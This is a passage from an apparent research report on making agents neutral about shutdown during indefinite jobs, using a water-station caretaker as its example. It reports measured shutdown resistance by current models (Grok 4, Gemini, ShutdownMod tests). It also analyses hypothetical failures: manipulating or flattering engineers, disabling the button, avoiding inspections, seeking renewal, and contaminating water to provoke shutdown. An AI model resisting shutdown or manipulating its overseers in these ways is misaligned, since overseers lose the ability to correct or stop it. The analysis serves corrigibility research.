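No experiment has tested whether neutrality extends to runs much longer than those in training. Even measuring what agents can do over months of work is hard. METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Those hours are the time a skilled person would need, so they aren't directly comparable with the length of a caretaker's service. Still, a town that relied on a caretaker for a thousand days, or 24,000 hours, would be relying on behaviour that nobody had observed for anything like that long.

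The main reply is again that POST is simple, so it should generalise better than a full set of human values. That is plausible, but other simple rules are consistent with the same training. A caretaker might learn to choose at random only when someone offers it two explicit options, or only between lengths of up to a hundred days. Training runs also can't include a case where the shutdown signal never comes.

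Some evidence from current models suggests that behaviour at one point in a run poorly predicts behaviour at another. *ShutdownMod* tested seven models not trained for neutrality. On one set of programming tasks, the share of responses that didn't comply with a stop request rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recorded work to 1.2% in the last. On another set, it peaked at about 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. In recorded sessions with real developers, it barely changed.

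Simulation can help because a computer can simulate a thousand days quickly. Developers could train on runs of up to a hundred days and test on runs of a thousand. Success on the longer runs would be encouraging, though a simulated day contains far fewer surprises than a real one.

### Exchange rates that drift

Developers also have to train the caretaker's length weights, and Thornley would do this with pairs of lotteries such as Early and Late. They need 999 exchange rates to cover a thousand lengths, and a rule for setting the rates if lengths are unlimited.

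If developers link each trajectory length only to the next, small errors accumulate. Suppose they want a daily factor of 0.999, but the caretaker learns 0.998. Its weight on an outcome a thousand days away would be too low by a factor of 2.7. For an investment that paid off after ten years, it would require a 1,500-fold return instead of a 39-fold one, so it would probably never replace an ageing pipe.

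Comparing lengths that are far apart works better. If developers linked one-day runs directly to thousand-day runs and got the exchange rate wrong by 5%, the daily factor would be off by only about 0.005%. They could set a few such links and train the caretaker to follow a smooth curve between them. The caretaker must still treat a choice about day 1,000 as seriously as one about tomorrow, and it must stop choosing at random and consistently pick an option once that option improves slightly.

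In an online discussion, a reader of the experimental work suggested another approach, which rewards the agent as though every length had come up a fixed number of times. Developers could average the scores at each length and then combine the averages using their chosen weights. The caretaker would gain nothing by making long runs more common, and it would learn the weights directly. However, it could raise its score without supplying any more water by steering its unlucky runs into lengths with little weight.

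### Time limits and real endings

Every simulation has to stop, even if the job it represents doesn't. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish a *true ending*, after which the agent can earn nothing more, from a *cut-off*, after which the task would have continued. Many algorithms estimate how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. At a true ending, they set this estimate to zero. At a cut-off, the usual correction is to add the estimate to the reward the agent has already earned. Without this correction, an agent with an endless job could learn that nothing after the time limit matters.

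The correction causes errors if the software treats a shutdown as a cut-off. With a discount factor of 0.999, a caretaker that supplies ten good days and then shuts down should score about 10, and one that supplies a hundred should score about 95. If the software adds the value of the good days that would have followed, both score 1,000. The caretaker would learn to plan as though its work continued after every shutdown. The score would no longer reflect the length of the run, so dividing it by the best possible score for that length would give the wrong result.

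The opposite mistake is to treat every time limit as a shutdown. If all the long simulations stopped on day 100, the caretaker might learn to neglect any upkeep that would only help after that. DReST would also count all these runs as 100 days long, although the caretaker had not chosen that length.

Developers can avoid both mistakes by ending some runs with an explicit shutdown signal and treating only those as true endings. They could apply the correction to the remaining runs and group them as "longer than the limit". This looks like ordinary engineering, though someone would have to estimate the best possible score for that group. The problem didn't arise in the published experiments, because their tasks had real ends.

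Language models can also confuse the two kinds of stop. One request in *ShutdownMod* told the model that it had used 95% of its text budget and must stop at once. Some models took this as a reason to finish quickly. When the models couldn't check who had sent a request, this wording led to the highest non-compliance rates, 20.6% on one set of tasks and 31.1% on the other.

### Later training for reliability

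A caretaker that satisfied POST when its developers finished training it could lose the property through further training. A town wants its pumps to keep running, so the obvious way to improve the caretaker is to reward it for each good day, but that reward favours long runs.

The longer the job can last, the more easily ordinary training overrides neutrality. Suppose half of the later training uses DReST with series of 32 runs, and the other half is ordinary training that gives a reward of 0.1 for each good day. If the caretaker can choose between ten days and twenty, it ends up choosing twenty about 78% of the time. If the choice is between ten days and a thousand, it ends up always choosing a thousand.

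Thornley and his coauthors point out that developers can attach the DReST factor to any reward. This should prevent the problem if everyone who retrains the agent keeps the factor in place throughout, but a town that adapted the caretaker to its own station might leave it out.

Even without such training, some current models put their task ahead of a shutdown. In the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72% of the time after being told to comply. According to Thorstad, the figure fell only to 67% when the model was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the model was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

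Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a Palisade Research environment where others had reported shutdown resistance. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and the resistance vanished when the prompt said that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down also ended the resistance, as did telling them that a more capable system would replace them. He adds that most of the resistance in the original study came from Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

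These findings suggest that the models were trying to finish their work, not to survive for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring for a caretaker. A model trying to finish a list of problems can stop resisting shutdown when it reaches the end, but a caretaker's work is never complete. The goal in the follow-up also came from the prompt, so a clearer prompt could override it. The follow-up doesn't show whether an instruction would work as well against a habit of staying on that came from months of reliability training.

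*ShutdownMod* provides more recent evidence on both points. When its models could check a request's signature, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases across 63,000 tests, depending on the set of tasks. Clarity helped, since without a way to check, the rate for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and for Fable 5 from 0% to 23%. But clarity wasn't always enough. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses there, the model gave the task's priority as its reason.

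Requests that cancelled the *task* had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three sets. If this also holds for jobs that never end, engineers may do better to tell a caretaker agent that its responsibility has ended than to tell it only to stop.

A caretaker spends much of its time overcoming obstacles, such as blocked filters, power cuts and people who lock it out of the control room. In another online discussion, a commenter suggested that an agent trained to get around obstacles might come to treat shutdown as one more. Thornley replied that this could plausibly happen if nothing else in the training dealt with shutdown, but that he didn't expect it in an agent also trained for neutrality. He compared it to training a model to misbehave when it sees "2024", which may also make it misbehave when it sees "2023". Developers can prevent this by also training the model to behave well when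 it sees "2023".

The comparison supports the claim that training can teach an agent to tell two similar situations apart when it includes both, but it is less convincing for situations that training leaves out. A caretaker would meet thousands of obstacles for every shutdown, and some would closely resemble a shutdown, such as an engineer cutting the power without sending the signal. Later training would need to keep including real shutdown signals so that the caretaker didn't learn only from ordinary obstacles.

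### A test on a job that doesn't end

Developers could test many of these possible failures in a simulated pumping station. The job would never be finished, and the agent would earn a reward for each good day. Each day, simulated engineers would shut the agent down with some probability that its own actions could change. This would fill a gap that *ShutdownMod* acknowledges. Its tests begin only when a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

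The agent would train on runs of up to a hundred days and then take charge of the station for a thousand or more. It would occasionally face choices like those in the table. An agent that had learned only to leave the shutdown time alone would look neutral in the first two rows but not in the others.

| Choice | Maximises expected total | Answers at random | Leaves shutdown time alone | Neutral |
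|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 0.1 of a good day to gain 10 days of expected service | Always | Half the time | Never | Never |
| Give up 0.1 of a good day to gain 10,000 days of expected service | Always | Half the time | Never | Never |
| Gain 0.1 of a good day at every length, but halve a 1,000-day expected service | Never | Half the time | Never | Always |
| Lengthen expected service at no cost | Always | Half the time | Never | Half the time |

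The contrast between the first two rows matters most for an indefinite responsibility. If the agent refused to give anything up for ten more days but often did so for ten thousand, its neutrality would be too weak for an endless job, even if it did well in short tests. Separate choices about overhauls would show whether it had learned the intended length weights.

Developers could usefully compare four versions of the agent. One would be trained only on ordinary reward and another on DReST. The other two would start from the DReST version and then be trained for reliability, one with the DReST factor and one without it. Developers could also give some agents records of earlier runs, to see whether memory leads them to plan choices they would otherwise make at random.

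Developers could test a language model's response to long service without waiting years. *ShutdownMod* can use another agent's recorded history, so they could give a model a three-year maintenance log and send it a stop request on the last day. The log would have to fit in the model's context window, and reading about three years of work may not affect a model as doing the work would.

Finally, the test would have to be very large, because rare failures add up over a long period of service. If a caretaker had one opportunity a day to resist shutdown and took it 0.1% of the time, it would have about a 63% chance of resisting at least once in a thousand days. To keep that chance below 10%, the daily rate would have to be about 0.01% or less. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 independent trials without a failure, compared with the 9,000 trials that *ShutdownMod*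 ran for each model.

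## Do other ways of making an agent indifferent to its stopping time do better?

POST drops complete preferences so that an agent won't sacrifice anything to change how long it runs. Other proposals keep preferences complete and change the agent's reward, its learning rule or the terms of its job. None of their papers discusses the caretaker, so the caretaker cases below are this report's own applications of their definitions.

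### Paying the agent for the future it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. To make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, he changes its utility function. Suppose an event X, such as a quantum measurement, determines whether they go off. Among the possible worlds with the same history up to X, let U₁ be the AI's average utility if the explosives go off and U₀ its average utility if they don't. Armstrong adds U₀ − U₁ to the utility of every world with an explosion. Both outcomes then have the same average utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing their odds.

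If the caretaker receives this compensation whenever the engineers press the button, it has no reason to flatter them. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, the future water is worth 999 good days to the caretaker each evening, and it receives 999 as compensation if the button is pressed.

Without discounting, only the chance of being stopped keeps the expected total finite, and compensation cancels its effect. At a constant hazard of 0.01, the caretaker expects 100 good days. Compensation for a press on the first evening raises this to 101, because a press that evening no longer reduces the total. Compensation on each of the first thousand evenings raises it to 1,100, and compensation on every evening makes it infinite. Armstrong's proof assumes that each possible world has a real-valued utility, so it doesn't cover this case.

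With discounting, the caretaker plans as though nobody would ever shut it down. It is exactly as willing to do an overhaul as a neutral+ caretaker whose geometric length weights have the same factor.

Armstrong's correction makes an AI indifferent to how X turns out, but not to whether X takes place. Suppose the engineers inspect the station and then either shut the caretaker down or limit the pumps to 90% of their output. The correction makes shutdown worth as much to the caretaker as the limited future, about 899 good days. Without an inspection it expects 999, so it would give up almost 100 good days to prevent an inspection. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar flaw in a naive version of the scheme, which credits the agent with whatever value it expects once it has reached the state with the button. The agent may then avoid that state, or turn itself into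 an agent without a button. Basing the credit on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown should help. The caretaker would then get 999 for a shutdown, and only the limit on the pumps would give it a reason to dislike inspections.

A firm retirement date causes a different problem. Armstrong warns that if the AI works out that one outcome of X is impossible, the correction can involve dividing zero by zero. A caretaker that is certain to stop on day 30 has no possible worlds in which it carries on, so there is nothing to calculate its compensation from.

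Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a simpler way to make an agent act as though an event will never happen. If an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet changes its reward only if the coin lands tails. But this requires an event whose probability the agent can't affect. If the caretaker got a fixed reward for every run that ended with a press, it would try to prevent presses if that reward were 0 and to cause them if it were large enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke can also make a reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default routine, but they say this doesn't suit people who want actual control over the agent. Their model also assigns rewards only to complete histories of a fixed length, which an endless job never produces.

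### Holtman's correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. By default, people press a button at the end of the sixth timestep, after which each petrol car earns −2. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press at every positive level of lobbying power that Holtman tried. At one of those levels, he also varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent did not lobby when this reward was exactly 2, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5.

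Holtman instead has the agent calculate a correction when people press the button:

correction = V_N − V_S.

V_N is what the agent could still have earned under its normal reward, and V_S is what it can earn under the reward that applies after the button press. The corrected agent built petrol cars for six timesteps and electric cars after that, regardless of how much lobbying power it had.

These simulations used a discount factor of 0.9 and a factory that lasts 25 timesteps. Holtman's definitions allow a discount factor of 1, but V_N would then be infinite for a caretaker with endless good days ahead.

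Thornley claims that such agents have no incentive to stay responsive to shutdown commands. This seems too strong for Holtman's agent, which protects the goals it will have after the button is pressed, as long as a press remains possible. Roughly, the correction subtracts what the agent would earn by pursuing those goals well. If the agent let something corrupt them, it would later earn less than the correction had subtracted.

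Holtman's correction doesn't protect the button in the same way. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered production in that timestep by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman concludes that designers must make sure interference reduces production, which is close to Thornley's ReSIC condition. A caretaker with Holtman's correction would also install backup power that happened to disconnect the button.

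The caretaker would probably leave its pump controllers unstoppable too. If they kept running after a press, it would earn less under its shutdown reward, but V_S would fall by the same amount and the correction would make up for the loss. The caretaker therefore wouldn't give up even 0.01 of a good day to make them respond to the signal. Holtman says his agents meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions, including the one about created agents. He adds that one of his later papers describes an agent that meets all five and is still less corrigible than people would like.

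The agent will even give up the protection of its goals for a large enough gain. In one simulation, it could get extra cars by deleting its own correction, and it refused to do so for four cars but agreed for six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make an agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites. Over decades of upgrades, a caretaker could come across such a trade without anyone intending a bribe.

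### Interruptions that the agent doesn't learn from

Engineers often want to pause an agent rather than end its run, and even a neutral caretaker may resist a pause that comes without a shutdown signal. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* addresses such pauses. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather.

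Their solution is to make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. During an interruption, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, instead of the policy it has learned. In each situation it does so with probability θ × I, where I is the chance that the situation triggers an interruption and θ is the chance that a triggered interruption takes effect.

They call a learned policy *safely interruptible* if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of values of θ, rising towards 1, under which the learned policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The strong version requires the shortfall to tend to zero over time, while the weak version requires this only of the average shortfall.

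Whether an algorithm passes depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning meets the strong version because it assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, so forced actions don't distort its estimates. Sarsa fails because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. A version of Sarsa that draws this action from the agent's own policy passes. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They don't know whether the result extends easily to policy-search algorithms, which include REINFORCE, the algorithm used to test DReST.

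This would help with the noisy caretaker, which had a reason to hide its noise once the engineers began locking it out of the pumps. If the lock-out worked by overriding its actions, a caretaker that used Q-learning would eventually choose as if the lock-outs didn't exist, and so make its noise openly. (It would also never learn from them to be quiet.)

The theorems limit how reliably the button works, but not how often people can press it. If every press took effect from the start, the agent might never explore enough to learn the best policy. In the proof for the idealised agent, θ, the probability that a press takes effect, is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at timestep *t*. If each timestep is a day, a press fails about 14% of the time on day 1,000 and about 12% after ten years. For Q-learning, developers can make failures much rarer by choosing a smaller constant, though the agent may then learn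 more slowly in situations where people often interrupt it.

Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep the scores finite, so a safely interruptible caretaker can be as patient about upkeep as its discount factor allows. But the result for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which is impossible after a permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong leave to future work interruptions that are scheduled or announced in advance. People would want the agent to prepare for these, but an agent that learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

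### Making shutdown more attractive

Raising or lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't affect how an agent behaves if its run has a fixed length, but it can make a great difference if the agent might stop. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, 2016) shows this for idealised learning agents, treating death as a reward of zero from then on. An agent with positive rewards tries to survive, but if designers shift the same rewards below zero, it tries to die.

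A shift somewhere between these extremes would leave the agent indifferent, but it is very hard to set accurately for an endless job. If the caretaker's average day is worth 0.9, developers could subtract 0.9 from each day it runs. An error of 0.01 in this figure adds up to only 0.05 of a good day over a five-day job, but to ten good days for a caretaker with a discount factor of 0.999. The right figure also changes as the pumps age.

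In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. The AI would do useful work in exchange for being shut down, and it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. Thornley thinks shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to be very useful, though he mentions this proposal as a different view.

Promising an agent shutdown in return for its work suits one that maps the town's pipes, because the engineers can shut it down when it delivers the map. The caretaker has no final product to deliver, so the engineers would have to promise it shutdown after a period of good service. At a daily discount factor of 0.999, shutdown after a year is worth 0.69 times as much to the caretaker as shutdown tonight. It would therefore rather contaminate the water today than serve for a year, if contamination made the engineers shut it down.

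Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the worry that such an AI will manipulate people into shutting it down. The worry is especially serious when the AI runs a water supply. The engineers could discourage sabotage by refusing to press the shutdown button afterwards, but they would need to press it to stop the sabotage.

### Deferring to people

An agent might also accept shutdown because it thinks people know better. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either lets it act or switches it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves similar results for a robot that learns what a person wants from their stated preferences. If the person never makes mistakes,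 deferring is never worse than the other options. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring can be best only if the robot is uncertain about what they want.

Suppose the caretaker is considering flushing the water mains, which would give the town either 10 more good days or 20 fewer. The engineers know which, but may make mistakes. The table shows the expected value of each option.

| Caretaker's confidence that flushing is good | Flush at once | Do nothing | Defer to engineers who are always right | Defer to engineers who are wrong 20% of the time |
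|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

A new caretaker defers even to fallible engineers because it is uncertain what the town wants. After years of service, it has learned enough about what the town wants that it is certain enough to flush the mains without asking.

Thorstad relies on a distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers dropping it once told to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem concerns only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. An agent that respects people's wishes might well mind having interfered if they have just asked it to shut down.

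A request could also change the agent's mind by warning it of harm, but an endless job gives the warning more to outweigh. Say the request convinces the caretaker that there is a 10% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster. With 999 good days at stake, it stops only if the disaster would be worse than losing about 9,000 good days. With five good days left in a short job, a disaster worth 45 would be enough. (An agent that counted the water its successor delivered would need much less persuading.)

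Sven Neth gives two reasons for doubt in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). An agent may not value learning what people want, and even one that does may not be certain it will learn their actual preferences. Benavoli and colleagues treat a related question as open, since an AI might decide not to update its beliefs when people tell it their preferences. Such a caretaker could ignore the request or prevent it.

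### Putting obedience first

Developers could reward the agent for following shutdown instructions. Benavoli and colleagues show that a fixed bonus must exceed any difference in the value of the agent's work, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the agent couldn't tell good work from bad, because adding the value of any task to infinity still gives infinity.

Their answer is a *lexicographic* utility, which is a list of numbers in order of priority. The first records whether the agent followed people's instructions about shutdown, and the second measures how well it did its work. The second matters only when two options tie on the first.

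For an undiscounted caretaker, each day is another task and no finite bonus is enough, so strict priority is a natural solution. With a discount factor of 0.999, an ordinary bonus of 1,000 good days would be enough. But strict priority doesn't help the undiscounted caretaker compare two overhauls, because the second-priority number is still infinite.

Benavoli and colleagues discuss people's incomplete preferences, whereas under POST the agent's preferences are incomplete. If people must choose between options they can't compare, their choices will vary. A robot that is certain it knows what they want will treat this variation as error and stop deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that they can't compare two options. They mention that incompleteness and lexicographic priorities can coexist, but don't apply this to how long an agent runs.

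Their model also starts with the instruction already given. Before the engineers decide, the caretaker can expect to obey whatever they decide, so its options tie on the first number. The second number is higher if they let it run, so it would flatter them to prevent a request to stop, even though it would have obeyed that request. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't deal with time, and that an agent may give something up now to manipulate the button later.

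POST might fill this gap if it governed the caretaker's preferences about its work and obedience took priority over those preferences. The caretaker would then obey a request and wouldn't sacrifice anything to prevent one. But strict priorities handle small risks badly. Benavoli and colleagues note that a literal ban on killing could stop a robot from ever driving. They think shutdown instructions are clear enough to avoid most of this trouble. Even so, almost any repair to the station's network has some chance of blocking a request, and a caretaker that put obedience strictly first might never attempt one. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build such priorities into an agent for future work.

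### Dividing the job into fixed terms

A town could avoid infinite totals by appointing its caretaker for a fixed term and deciding at the end whether to renew. The caretaker would stop unless people renewed the appointment. If an engineer forgot to do this, the town would lose its water supply, but it would not be left with a caretaker that nobody had agreed to keep.

Shorter terms also give an ordinary maximiser of expected good days less to gain from resisting shutdown during the term. The table shows how much the maximiser gains by halving a daily hazard of 0.01, if it cares only about the current term.

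| Term | Good days at hazard 0.01 | Good days at hazard 0.005 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26.0 | 27.9 | 1.9 |
| 365 days | 97.4 | 167.9 | 70.5 |
| No end | 100 | 200 | 100 |

But a caretaker that cares only about the current term neglects what comes after it. From day 166 of a 365-day term, it would refuse an overhaul that takes 200 days to produce a net benefit, even if it were certain to complete the term. On the last day it would burn out the motors for a little more water. In a 30-day term it would never do the overhaul.

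An inspection at the end of each term could correct this, if the caretaker's score included the condition of the pumps and pipes. The caretaker would then do the overhaul whenever the inspector gave it credit for more than the one good day lost to the overhaul. Unlike making the caretaker impatient, this lets the town keep the terms short and still reward long-term care. The engineers would also have to inspect the station after an early shutdown, or the caretaker would have an extra reason to avoid being shut down before the inspection.

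Success then depends on whether the caretaker comes to value renewal. Suppose it counts good days across all its 30-day terms, always completes them, and has a 90% chance of renewal after each one, so it expects to serve ten terms. Raising that chance to 95% would double its expected service from 300 days to 600, which gives it a strong reason to flatter whoever decides. This is the original problem again, except that the caretaker now has a reason to influence the renewal decision instead of the button.

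Training can create this preference by accident. If the software treats the end of a term as a cut-off and adds the value of later terms, the caretaker learns that renewal is worth a great deal. Developers should therefore treat the end of each term as final.

The town's choices could have the same effect even if no caretaker cared about renewal. Suppose many towns replace each caretaker they don't renew with a copy of one that another town kept. If flatterers are renewed 95% of the time and other caretakers 90%, flatterers would grow from 10% of all caretakers to about 25% after twenty terms.

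Fixed terms and neutrality may work better together. If every term ends with a shutdown signal, the caretaker has finitely many possible trajectory lengths, so Thornley's proof of Neutrality+ applies without needing to be extended. Renewal comes after the signal, so a neutral caretaker has no reason to seek it, provided its score doesn't count anything that happens after the signal. The caretaker's concern for the station's future would still have to come from the inspection.

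The last table compares the schemes for a caretaker that its engineers can shut down on any evening.

| Scheme | Finite comparisons? | Upkeep | Resistance to shutdown | Announced retirement | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality+ | With suitable length weights | As patient as the weights | Won't pay to resist, but may disable the button by accident | Ignores it | DReST for POST; nobody has tested one for the weights |
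| Compensation for shutdown | Only with discounting | As patient as the discount factor | Won't pay to resist a press, but may avoid inspections or disable the button by accident | Ignores it; a certain date can break the calculation | A reward correction, shown in simulations of an all-knowing agent |
| Safe interruptibility | Yes, through discounting | As patient as the discount factor | Doesn't learn to avoid pauses; no guarantee for final shutdown | Unsolved | Q-learning or modified Sarsa |
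| Seeking shutdown | Yes | Only what earns the shutdown | None, but may provoke shutdown | Tries to bring it forward | Ordinary reward for being shut down |
| Shifted rewards | With discounting or a steady hazard | Good if the caretaker is patient and expects to continue | Resists or seeks shutdown unless the shift is exact | Plans for it | Ordinary reward minus a constant |
| Deference to people | With discounting or a steady hazard | Good if the caretaker is patient and expects to continue | Grows as the caretaker becomes surer of what people want | Plans for it | Learning from stated preferences |
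| Obedience first | With discounting or a steady hazard | Good, unless the work might block a request | Obeys requests, but may prevent them | Plans for it | None yet |
| Fixed terms | Yes | Poor near the end of a term without an inspection | Weak in short terms, strong if it values renewal | Plans for it | Ordinary training that treats each term as a true ending |
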